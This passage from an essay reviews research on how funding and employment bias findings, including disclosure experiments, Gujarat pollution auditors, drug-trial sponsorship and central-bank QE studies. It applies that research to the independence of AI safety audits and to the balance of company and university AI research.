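In other laboratory experiments, disclosure has helped. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers get no such signal when an AI safety paper ends with a line disclosing that its authors work for the developer. They learn that there may be a bias, but not how large it is, and the authors probably do not know either.

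Readers may also discount industry-funded research indiscriminately. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues asked doctors to judge summaries of trials of three invented drugs in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012). They approached 503 internal medicine specialists; 269 took part, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what its summary disclosed about funding. The doctors rightly had more confidence in rigorous trials, but they were less willing to believe or act on a trial funded by a drug company, whatever its quality. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to NEJM Clinician.

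Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law center at Harvard, reports that Kesselheim's team worried about doctors marking down company-funded trials, because the team thought a trial's rigor should count for more than its funding. The doctors' caution has some merit, though, because a summary shows how a company ran one trial but not whether it withheld others. A careful reader can therefore learn something from the funding that isn't in the methods. In AI, the same habit could mislead. If a developer hires the researchers who are best at finding hazards, a reader who marks down all company research will rely more on weaker work from outside.

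It is also uncertain how much readers in ordinary life discount a trial because of its funding. The doctors in Kesselheim's study knew that the trials were not real and that the study was about funding. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm randomized trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing either one had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

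### Bankers and their profession

A profession's culture might weaken honesty even when no particular client is involved. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* with about 200 bank employees. They asked some about their work and others about their leisure, then had everyone report the results of their own coin flips. *Many faces of bankers' identity* (Vranka and Houdek, 2015), which is critical of the study, reports that the employees asked about work said they won 58.2 percent of the time, and the others 51.6 percent. Luck alone would give about 50 percent, so some of the first group had probably cheated.

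In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment elsewhere and found no significant increase in dishonesty among bankers who had been thinking about their jobs. But the two samples were quite different. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that only banks with a sound culture agreed. The original team made a similar point in reply, and added that its own bank was involved in trading and investment.

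The effect may exist in some banks and not in others, so the evidence is too weak to support any prediction about AI companies. Researchers who tried the experiment at frontier developers would probably face the same refusals, and the companies that agreed would tend to be those with the least to fear from the result.

### Auditors with a new paymaster

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they choose and pay. Under the rules, the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost up to 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

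Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two large cities, moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

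Toward the end of the second year, the college staff also repeated readings at plants under the old system. They found about 56 percent of readings within the legal limit, while the plants' own auditors had reported about 85 percent. The auditors had therefore falsely passed 28.8 percent of readings. Under the new system that share was about 5 percent, or 23.4 percentage points lower. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of the auditors' readings under the old system were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeats.

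Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of them in the second year). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the central fund was paying, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. The evidence is weaker in the smaller set of readings that the college staff had repeated, where the difference within firms could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

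Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one. About six months after the last audits, the difference was 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. For a common measure of organic pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per liter. But at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, the average reading was 191 milligrams per liter and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still break the law. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the 0.21 difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

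Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and they had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also followed the plants for only two years, and they warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

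Gujarat is poor evidence about unconscious bias, because an auditor who makes up a reading does so knowingly. But it helps explain why a flat fee made no visible difference to the agents in Moore's experiment, who still worked for a buyer or a seller. In Gujarat, the flat fee came with a new employer, and the plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

### Who should choose and pay AI's auditors

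Any plan to audit AI companies has to settle who chooses and pays the auditor. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor would repeat the arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat. This would be normal practice, since the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, but that is not a good reason to adopt it.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which an outside body would use to assign auditors at a set fee and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. If sincere people lean toward a client without knowing it, choosing auditors for their integrity will not solve the problem, but having someone other than the developer hire them might. A developer could still try to influence the outside body, but that is harder to do unnoticed than choosing a friendly auditor.

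The scheme would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas few organizations can test a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. This is sensible, but it also gives an auditor time to make friends and absorb the company's outlook. Model access is a bigger obstacle. The college staff could check an auditor's readings by going to the same chimney, but a second AI team can repeat a test only if the developer gives it the same version of the model and the same permissions. If the developer can cut off access at will, an auditor depends on the developer even when someone else pays the fee.

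Accuracy is also harder to reward when there is no agreed number to check against. Auditors would have to judge whether a model would deceive its users under pressure, which is more like the open accounting cases than like taking a reading from a chimney. Duflo and colleagues cite an economic theory that offers one way round this, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the checker reports it. An outside body could hide a known flaw in a test model and pay auditors partly by whether they find it. This would measure auditors' skill and honesty only on flaws that somebody has already thought of.

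Even accurate audits might not change what developers do. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could close them. AI has no licensing regulator with that power, so an honest audit would have to influence developers through customers, investors or legislators. The experiment gives no reason to think they would respond as strongly.

None of these experiments involved AI researchers or evaluators, and none recruited people who had entered a field because they thought its product might cause a catastrophe. Someone who expects a disaster has a personal reason to resist the influence of payment, whereas an auditor who approves doubtful accounts may never meet the investors who lose money. Some AI safety researchers have resigned over their employers' conduct. But the same fear could give researchers a stronger motive to believe that their own company is the careful one.

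Moore's first experiment could be adapted to test whether AI evaluators' judgements depend on who hires them. Experimenters would give evaluators the same ambiguous test results, tell a randomly chosen half that the developer had hired them and the rest that a government had, and compare how many in each group judged the model safe. Asking beforehand how likely each evaluator thought a catastrophe was would show whether the gap between the groups was smaller among the most worried.

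## Studies comparing findings by who paid for them

Experimenters can change who pays an auditor for two years, but not who funds a scientist's whole career. To study influence on that scale, researchers compare the findings of company-funded and independent studies and look for a difference, called a funding effect. The cause of a funding effect is much harder to establish than its existence, because companies choose what to fund and the money isn't randomly assigned.

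### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has by far the most evidence. Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), includes 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

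Lundh and colleagues report risk ratios, which here means the share of sponsored studies with a certain outcome divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For results that favored the sponsor's product, the ratio was 1.27 (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. For overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), or 67 in 100 from the same baseline. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference, since both intervals lie above 1. The ratio for harms came from only four papers, and its interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to be informative.

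The evidence was of moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83), so some of the bias probably arises when authors interpret their numbers.

Poor methods do not explain the gap. Randomization and patient follow-up were about as good in sponsored studies as in others, and blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment) was better. A reader who checks only the methods would miss the bias. But these comparisons do not establish Cochrane's conclusion that sponsorship "leads to" favorable results. Companies may run trials on better drugs, or test their drugs against weaker ones.

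One way around this is to look at trials that compare rival drugs. Bero and colleagues did this for statins, which lower cholesterol. Among industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favoring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker paid, though the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 93.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of exactly the same drugs. Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that had other funding. Oostrom extended the comparison to all the available double-blind trials of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. A drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement. It was also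 73 percent more likely to perform best in the trial.

Oostrom found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, so comparisons that don't match the drugs mix those choices with bias. Matching the drugs removes both effects, although two trials of the same drugs can still differ in ways nobody recorded.

Most of the remaining effect arose because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. The gap shrank considerably once Oostrom added unpublished trials. Trial length, dose and the kind of patient made little difference. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Norms about openness were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

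Among the most cited clinical trials of 2019 to 2022, results still favored the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. But heavily cited trials are unusual, since successful trials probably attract more citations.

Industry-sponsored studies can also report smaller effects than other studies do. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this when it combined 49 animal experiments. Favorable conclusions were still more common in the industry-sponsored experiments (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though this difference could be due to chance. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal results first. An AI developer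 may likewise want accurate tests before it releases a model, but be less candid in what it publishes about them.

### Energy centers and natural gas

*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) looks for a funding effect in the reports of 26 university energy centers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The study used the program VADER to score the tone of 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. Centers with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables such as wind and hydropower. Their tone on gas was similar to that of the American Gas Association, an industry group. Reports from other centers were more positive about solar and hydropower than about gas.

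Comparing gas with renewables at the same center controls for any tendency of a center to write positively about everything, but not for differences in what the centers study or for companies funding centers that already favored gas. Almond and colleagues also found that fossil-funded centers wrote more positively when they mentioned their own funders. Differences in subject matter are less likely to explain that, though some of it may be courtesy to donors.

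The study's critics have a stake in it. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) defend Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, where Bordoff works and which the study had labeled fossil-funded. They point out that VADER scores a sentence's overall tone, not its attitude to gas. It gave "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" a score of 0.735 on a scale from −1 to 1. About a third of the 1,556 "sentences" from the Columbia center were scraps such as table fragments and page headers, and VADER rated almost 80 percent of those positive. Overall, VADER rated 68 percent of the center's sentences positive, but when Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about each sentence's attitude to gas, it rated 24 percent positive and 65 percent neutral.

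These errors make VADER a poor measure of how favorably any one center writes about gas. They matter less for the gap between centers, because VADER would make similar mistakes with every center's sentences. Bordoff and Heal report ChatGPT's ratings only for their own center, so they would have to rescore the other centers too to show that the gap disappears.

Bordoff and Heal's complaint about the comparison group is more damaging. Many of the other centers work on climate and sustainability, whereas the Columbia center also covers geopolitics and markets, where gas may come up as a Russian export rather than a source of methane. In *Comments on Almond et al*, a shorter version of their critique, they add that the centers with less fossil-fuel funding were more favorable to oil than the fossil-funded ones. Most of the companies earn far more from oil than from gas, so a funding effect should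 appear for oil too. The energy study therefore shows a link between funding and tone on one fuel, but gives little reason to think the money caused it.

### Central bank staff on their own policy

The finance study is the closest match to in-house AI research, because it concerns employees judging their own employer's policy. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds with newly created money to try to revive the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of how well it worked. About 60 percent of the studies' authors worked for central banks, and most of the others were academics.

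The estimated peak gain in output was 0.72 percentage points higher in papers written entirely by central bank staff than in papers with no central bank authors, after controlling for the country and for the number and experience of the authors. That gap is large compared with the average estimate of 1.57 percent. For prices, the gap was 1.28 points and the average estimate was 1.42 percent. All of the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did.

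Fabo and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap other than bias. The gap was similar among papers that had passed peer review, so paper quality is unlikely to explain it. It also remained after they controlled for the type of economic model and the size of the bond-buying program. They could not rule out self-selection, in which people who believe in economic policy go to work for central banks and skeptics become academics.

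Fabo and colleagues also traced the authors' later careers. Among 33 cases in which a central bank author later had a recorded job update, 19 were promotions, 4 were demotions and 10 were neither. An estimated effect on output one standard deviation larger went with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist. Estimates for inflation showed no such link, and the link for output disappeared when they included authors with no recorded update. The link might also arise because enthusiastic employees work harder and earn promotion that way.

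Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is a useful contrast because its leaders opposed QE. Its researchers' estimates of the peak effect on output were on average 0.88 points lower than the academics', while those from other central banks were higher. This pattern would be expected if researchers follow their managers' views, but only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output. Managers do have the opportunity to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38 percent said management always reviews research papers before release, and 67 percent said the head of research must always approve them.

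If pressure from employers shaped the findings, researchers should judge their own bank's program most favorably. Fabo and colleagues found no sign of this, but few papers covered more than one country and the test was weak. The result therefore only slightly favors a shared outlook among central bankers over loyalty to one employer as the explanation.

In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) accept the findings on tone and careers but dispute the size of the gap, arguing that it depends on a few extreme estimates. For a program worth 1 percent of national income, the estimated gap in peak output is 0.15 percentage points with the original method, 0.04 with a method that gives less weight to extreme values, and practically zero with another. Neither of the two lower estimates is statistically significant. Weale and Wieladek are not neutral either, since they wrote one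 of the 54 papers while working at the Bank of England.

Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied, in a second paper called *Fifty shades of QE*, that the extreme estimates deserve their full weight because they have been so influential. Ben Bernanke cited one of them in a speech while he was chair of the Federal Reserve, and Weale's estimate is another of the extreme ones. The gap was positive at every point in the range of estimates and largest near the top, though it was not significant at most points.

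The difference in findings between typical central bank papers and typical academic ones is small and uncertain. But policymakers don't choose papers at random, and the most optimistic ones came from central banks. The same problem could arise in AI if legislators rely on a few prominent company reports.

In-house AI researchers, like central bank economists, work for an employer that pays them, promotes them and can review what they publish. But outsiders could study QE with public statistics on output and prices, so there were academic papers to compare. Researchers outside an AI company cannot study an unreleased model in the same way. AI company staff may also be under more pressure, because central banks have no product to sell.

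### What exists for AI and technology

Researchers studying AI funding have mostly counted citations and topics, not compared findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. The gap may exist because companies fund better work, or because they supply the software and models that other researchers have to cite.

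The full title also claims that company-funded papers are more insular and more biased toward recent work, but the evidence for both is thin. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percent more than the average paper cited them. In the other two groups, the tendency to cite papers from the same group was even stronger. The works cited were 4.79 years old on average in company-funded papers and 5.03 years old in unfunded papers, a difference of about three months. These comparisons don't show whether company money changes what a study finds. Gnewuch and colleagues also relied on acknowledgements, which can miss in-house work that nobody describes as funded.

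Incomplete disclosure is a serious problem for any comparison by funder. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding, collaboration or employment linking an author to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49 percent of the papers, but a reader could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties.

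Hidden ties make a funding effect look smaller than it is. If 70 percent of company-tied papers and 50 percent of independent ones reach a reassuring conclusion, the true gap is 20 points. But if 42 percent of the papers counted as independent have hidden ties, about 58 percent of the papers in that category will be reassuring, and the gap will appear to be only 12 points. The ties may also be more extensive than the study found. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

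Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found signs of bias in the choice of questions. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests individuals' reactions to false headlines, but rare in research on how the platforms work. Research on sharing draws attention to users rather than the product, which recalls fossil fuel companies' interest in personal carbon footprints. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that funding caused the difference. Companies may have been willing to share data on one subject and not the other, although that would also be a form of influence.

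For AI safety, the nearest equivalent is Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies' research increasingly favored alignment and testing before release over problems that appear in use. This may reflect the companies' interests, since research on harm to current customers could expose them to lawsuits. But a count of topics cannot distinguish that explanation from two others: only the companies can test a model before its release, and many of their safety researchers took the job because they worry most about future, more dangerous systems.

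### Why AI has no equivalent of the Cochrane review

Drug trials are well suited to comparison by funder because most reports declare who paid, and trials within a field are often similar enough to combine, as *Epistemic Corruption* points out. AI safety studies have no shared measure of success. One team may count how often a model lies to its user and another how often it helps with a cyberattack, and there is no agreed way to average the two. It is also unclear which results favor the developer. Evidence that a model can deceive its testers might alarm customers, but it might also make the model look powerful or the company look careful.

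There is also no general registry of AI safety studies. Oostrom could trace most of the funding effect in drug trials to missing trials because many that never reached a journal appeared in regulators' files, registries and company records. Nobody outside an AI developer can count the tests it ran but did not report. Medical journals pressed researchers to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. AI conferences could try the same, but they have less power because developers can get plenty of attention by publishing on their own websites.

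Finally, few independent studies test the same model the developer tested. Developers often test a pre-release version with different safeguards, and a newer model may have replaced it by the time outsiders publish. The small number of studies matters because, if half of independent studies were reassuring, researchers would need a little over 200 studies in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a risk ratio of 1.27.

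A planned study could manage with fewer by having several teams test the same models. It might cover ten models and two hazards, such as deceiving users and helping with cyberattacks. For each model, the developer's team, a rival developer's team, a government institute and an independent group would receive the same version with the same permissions. Every team would register its plans, run one common test, and then run any further tests it chose. All results would go into a public registry, with a delay for any that might help criminals. Readers would then rate how reassuring each report's conclusions were, without knowing which team had written it.

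Such a study could show where the bias arises as well as measure it. If the developer's team found less danger than the others on the common test, the bias would be in how it ran or scored the test. A gap that appeared only in the further tests would suggest that the team had chosen gentler methods. If the teams reported the same numbers but drew different conclusions, the bias would be in the interpretation. The study should include a rival developer because its staff share the industry's outlook but have no interest in flattering this model. If both developers' teams were more reassuring than the outsiders, shared outlook would be a better explanation than loyalty to an employer.

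Developers would know they were being compared and might behave unusually well. They could also run private tests before registering anything. A cheaper study of already published work would avoid the first problem, provided researchers' ties were looked up in CVs rather than taken from disclosure statements.

### Results and the choice of questions

When an AI model is public and the hazard is easy to measure, funding probably affects results less than it does in drug research. Outsiders can repeat such a test in a day, so a developer that publishes a flattering number risks quick embarrassment. Developers also lack one of the drug companies' main motives for skewing results, since they don't need favorable findings to win a regulator's approval.

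The effect is probably larger for unreleased models and for a developer's internal use of AI. Selective publication accounted for most of the effect in the drug trials Oostrom studied, and an AI developer has more freedom to withhold results than drug companies have had since trial registration began. The researchers' commitment to reducing risk may lead them to report their findings accurately, but they don't decide alone what their employer releases. If the company has also hired the researchers best at finding hazards, as in the selection model, its published work could look more candid than everyone else's and still leave out the worst results.

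Bias in the choice of questions may well matter more than bias in results, and a review like Cochrane's would not detect it. Suppose developers pay for 100 honest studies of whether models resist misuse by criminals, and for none on whether chatbots make lonely people more dependent. Comparing company-funded with independent studies of misuse would give a risk ratio of 1, but the public would know much more about misuse than about dependence. Independent researchers could fill this gap if they had the money and the data, but the companies hold most of the records of how people use their models.

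Researchers could test for this bias by following university groups before and after they accept a developer's money or model access, and comparing them with similar groups that applied and were turned down. If the supported groups moved away from questions about products already on sale and the rejected groups did not, the developer's support would be the likely cause.

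## Counts of where knowledge and researchers are found

A company can influence university research only where universities still do much of the research. Many people think AI knowledge comes from companies, unlike knowledge about drugs, finance and energy, which came from universities.

Several counts bear on the first half of that claim. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, covers models, publications and new PhDs. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) by their authors' employers. Strauss and colleagues counted the safety papers whose topics they compared. The companies' share ranges from about a tenth to more than nine tenths:

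| What the count covers | Year | Companies' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 92% | Stanford HAI |
| New AI PhDs in the US and Canada, by first job | 2024 | 65% | Stanford HAI |
| AI preprints with at least one company author | 2025 | 35% | Maganur and Kejriwal |
| Safety papers from five companies and six US universities | 2020 to early 2025 | 33% | Strauss and colleagues |
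| AI publications | 2024 | 11% | Stanford HAI |

### Models and papers

People usually quote the count of AI models, which comes from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. It chooses models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Of the 95 models from 2025, companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, a university made one, and other organizations made two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42.

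In 2010 companies made 11 percent of the largest models, and by 2021 they made 96 percent. These figures are good evidence about who can afford to build a leading model. They are weaker evidence about where knowledge comes from, because a model combines ideas from many places but is credited only to whoever trained it.

A count of publications gives a minor conference paper the same weight as the 2017 work in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Counting only the most cited papers is a rough correction. According to Stanford HAI, companies working without universities produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022, but only six of those of 2024. Joint papers are counted separately, so companies contributed to more than six of the 2024 papers; Google employees contributed to seven. The decline may also mean that companies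 are publishing less of their best work. Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep findings internal. If so, companies' share of papers could fall even as their share of knowledge rises.

The share of preprints with a company author changed little between 2021 and 2025, going from 38 percent to 35 percent of papers with a known type of employer, while the yearly total rose from 12,520 to 44,832. More than a third of the 2025 papers had no clear affiliation. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand and found that 62 percent were purely academic, so companies probably did not produce a large majority of this group.

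*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked institutions by how many papers they published on language models. Companies, notably Google, dominated the early years, but by 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities in China and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. A large university can lead such a ranking without having produced any of the most important papers.

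About a quarter of the 2025 preprints with known affiliations had both academic and company authors. Maganur and Kejriwal compared the number of joint papers with the number expected by chance. If four fifths of all authors were academics, for example, random teams of four would include both kinds of author 59 percent of the time. In all the major subfields, joint papers fell well short of the number expected by chance. But researchers everywhere write mostly with colleagues from their own institution, so the shortfall does not mean that the two groups avoid each other. With a quarter of papers written jointly, companies still have plenty of opportunity to offer access, and a shared outlook can still develop.

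### Where new researchers go

In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went to industry. By 2022, among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, universities or government, 77 percent went to industry. That share fell to 65 percent in 2024.

In Stanford HAI's figures, industry took 280 new PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, so a drop in company hiring did not cause the fall. The number going to universities rose from 79 to 145 over the same period. From 2010 to 2024, the number going to universities doubled from 72, and the number going to industry almost quadrupled from 76. The profession outside companies is therefore growing, but more slowly than companies' research staff.

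Stanford HAI thinks the recent figures challenge the idea of an academic "brain drain", but a count of graduates gives every graduate equal weight and leaves out professors who move later. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security, 2026), cite a model based on nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio compares two very different groups and doesn't show how many people left, but it suggests that companies attract a disproportionate number of the young researchers whose criticism would be taken seriously.

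### Whose ideas spread

In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) studied whose ideas other researchers take up, which counts of papers and graduates do not show. They used the abstracts and citations of about 166,000 AI papers, treated recurring phrases as ideas, and measured how often papers that cited a phrase's source also used the phrase. If ten papers cite company papers that use a certain phrase, and four of the ten use it too, the phrase has a sticking factor of 40 percent for companies. They calculated the figure for universities in the same way, using papers that cite academic work.

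Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference in how well phrases spread overall between purely academic papers and papers written entirely by staff of the largest technology companies. But when they compared the same phrases in both groups, the companies' versions spread best and the academic versions worst. This comparison is fairer because some phrases catch on more easily whoever uses them. Companies' ideas therefore seem to have an advantage, though it might come from free software or a famous name rather than the quality of the ideas.

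The study measures uptake rather than origin. If a university group coins a phrase and Google repeats it, researchers who pick it up from the Google paper count toward Google's influence. The list of 17 companies is also old. It includes the technology companies that were among the world's 60 most valuable between 2016 and 2019, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing. Warsaw University of Technology's summary of the study, *Large corporations or academia*, suggests that continued collaboration may benefit both sides. That may be true, but the results would also fit a field in which academics follow companies' lead.

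Other studies have similar gaps. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) identified 26 innovations by company researchers that are used in large language models, but it left out innovations with only academic authors, so it cannot show what share came from companies. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that industry teams tend to be cited more and to produce more state-of-the-art models, but it also notes that the first advances in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, came from universities.

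### Safety research

Safety research has a different history from AI research in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, dates from 2000, and Oxford University opened its Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Both were studying the dangers of advanced AI years before OpenAI (2015) or Anthropic (2021) existed. Companies later contributed some of the central methods. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 how to train a system using people's judgments of its behavior.

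The field still includes many kinds of employer. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers partly from a list of organizations that includes companies, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The list does not measure size, since an organization with five researchers gets one entry, just like one with hundreds.

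AI safety research has also grown so fast that its early years are a poor guide to the field today. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers at the conferences it studied in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Nearly all of this work was therefore published when companies were already building most of the leading models. The study does not break the papers down by employer.

Strauss and colleagues counted 795 safety and reliability papers from the six universities in their sample and 383 from the five companies. Because many papers have authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues also credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors. This gave the universities 438 papers and the companies 255, raising the companies' share from 33 to 37 percent. Companies' share of the whole field is probably lower, because the sample includes several of the biggest developers but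 leaves out nonprofits, government institutes and every other university.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. There is also a gap in generative AI research as a whole, where company papers averaged about 78 citations and university papers about 22. Some of those citations may only credit the models that researchers used.

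None of these studies counts staff. Someone who tests models inside a company may never publish, so counts of papers could seriously understate how much safety expertise companies employ. A useful headcount would record who pays each full-time safety researcher, which models that person can study, and whether they need permission to publish.

Working at a university does not guarantee independence either. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading universities. Among the AI faculty whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Giziński and colleagues also cite the project's findings that 59 percent of papers in top journals on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to such a company, and that companies tended to give universities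 more when the companies' public image got worse. These results predate ChatGPT and show that researchers outside the industry had close financial ties to it even before the current boom, but they do not show that the money changed anyone's findings.

### Where drugs came from

The claim that drug knowledge came from universities draws much of its support from a few famous cases, and systematic counts are less clear. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists insulin, penicillin and the technology behind mRNA vaccines among the achievements of academic laboratories.

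*Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016* (Galkina Cleary et al., 2018) found research funded by the US National Institutes of Health behind every one of the 210 new drugs approved in those years. *The importance of new companies for drug discovery* (Kneller, 2010) examined who discovered 252 new drugs approved between 1998 and 2007, and traced only about a quarter of them to universities.

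Both counts can be right, because they measure different stages of the work. Suppose a university laboratory discovers that a protein helps tumors grow, and ten years later a company makes a molecule that blocks the protein. The drug counts as based on public research under Galkina Cleary's method and as the company's discovery under Kneller's. Most of the public research that Galkina Cleary and colleagues found concerned the drugs' biological targets, not the drugs themselves.

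Finding public research behind every drug is also an easy test to pass, because scientists publish thousands of papers on a well-known target and the world's largest funder of medical research has probably paid for at least one of them. Kneller's test is harder, but it may undervalue universities, because a company could not have designed a drug without knowing about the protein it targets. Universities also discovered a larger share of the scientifically innovative drugs than of all drugs. Together with biotechnology companies, they discovered about half of the innovative ones.

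AI looks much less unusual by the same two tests. Every leading language model depends on ideas from universities, so AI would probably pass Galkina Cleary's test as easily as drugs did. On a test like Kneller's, universities made about 1 percent of the notable models of 2025, or 6 percent counting joint projects, compared with about a quarter of new drugs. The difference is large, but companies made most of the products in both industries.

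The balance of public and private funding differs more. In recent decades, companies have paid for roughly half of drug research, and governments and nonprofits for the rest. In AI, companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion in 2021, while US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is global and covers much more than research, but the gap is wide enough to show that public funders play a far smaller role in AI than in medicine.

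### What Exxon and the banks knew

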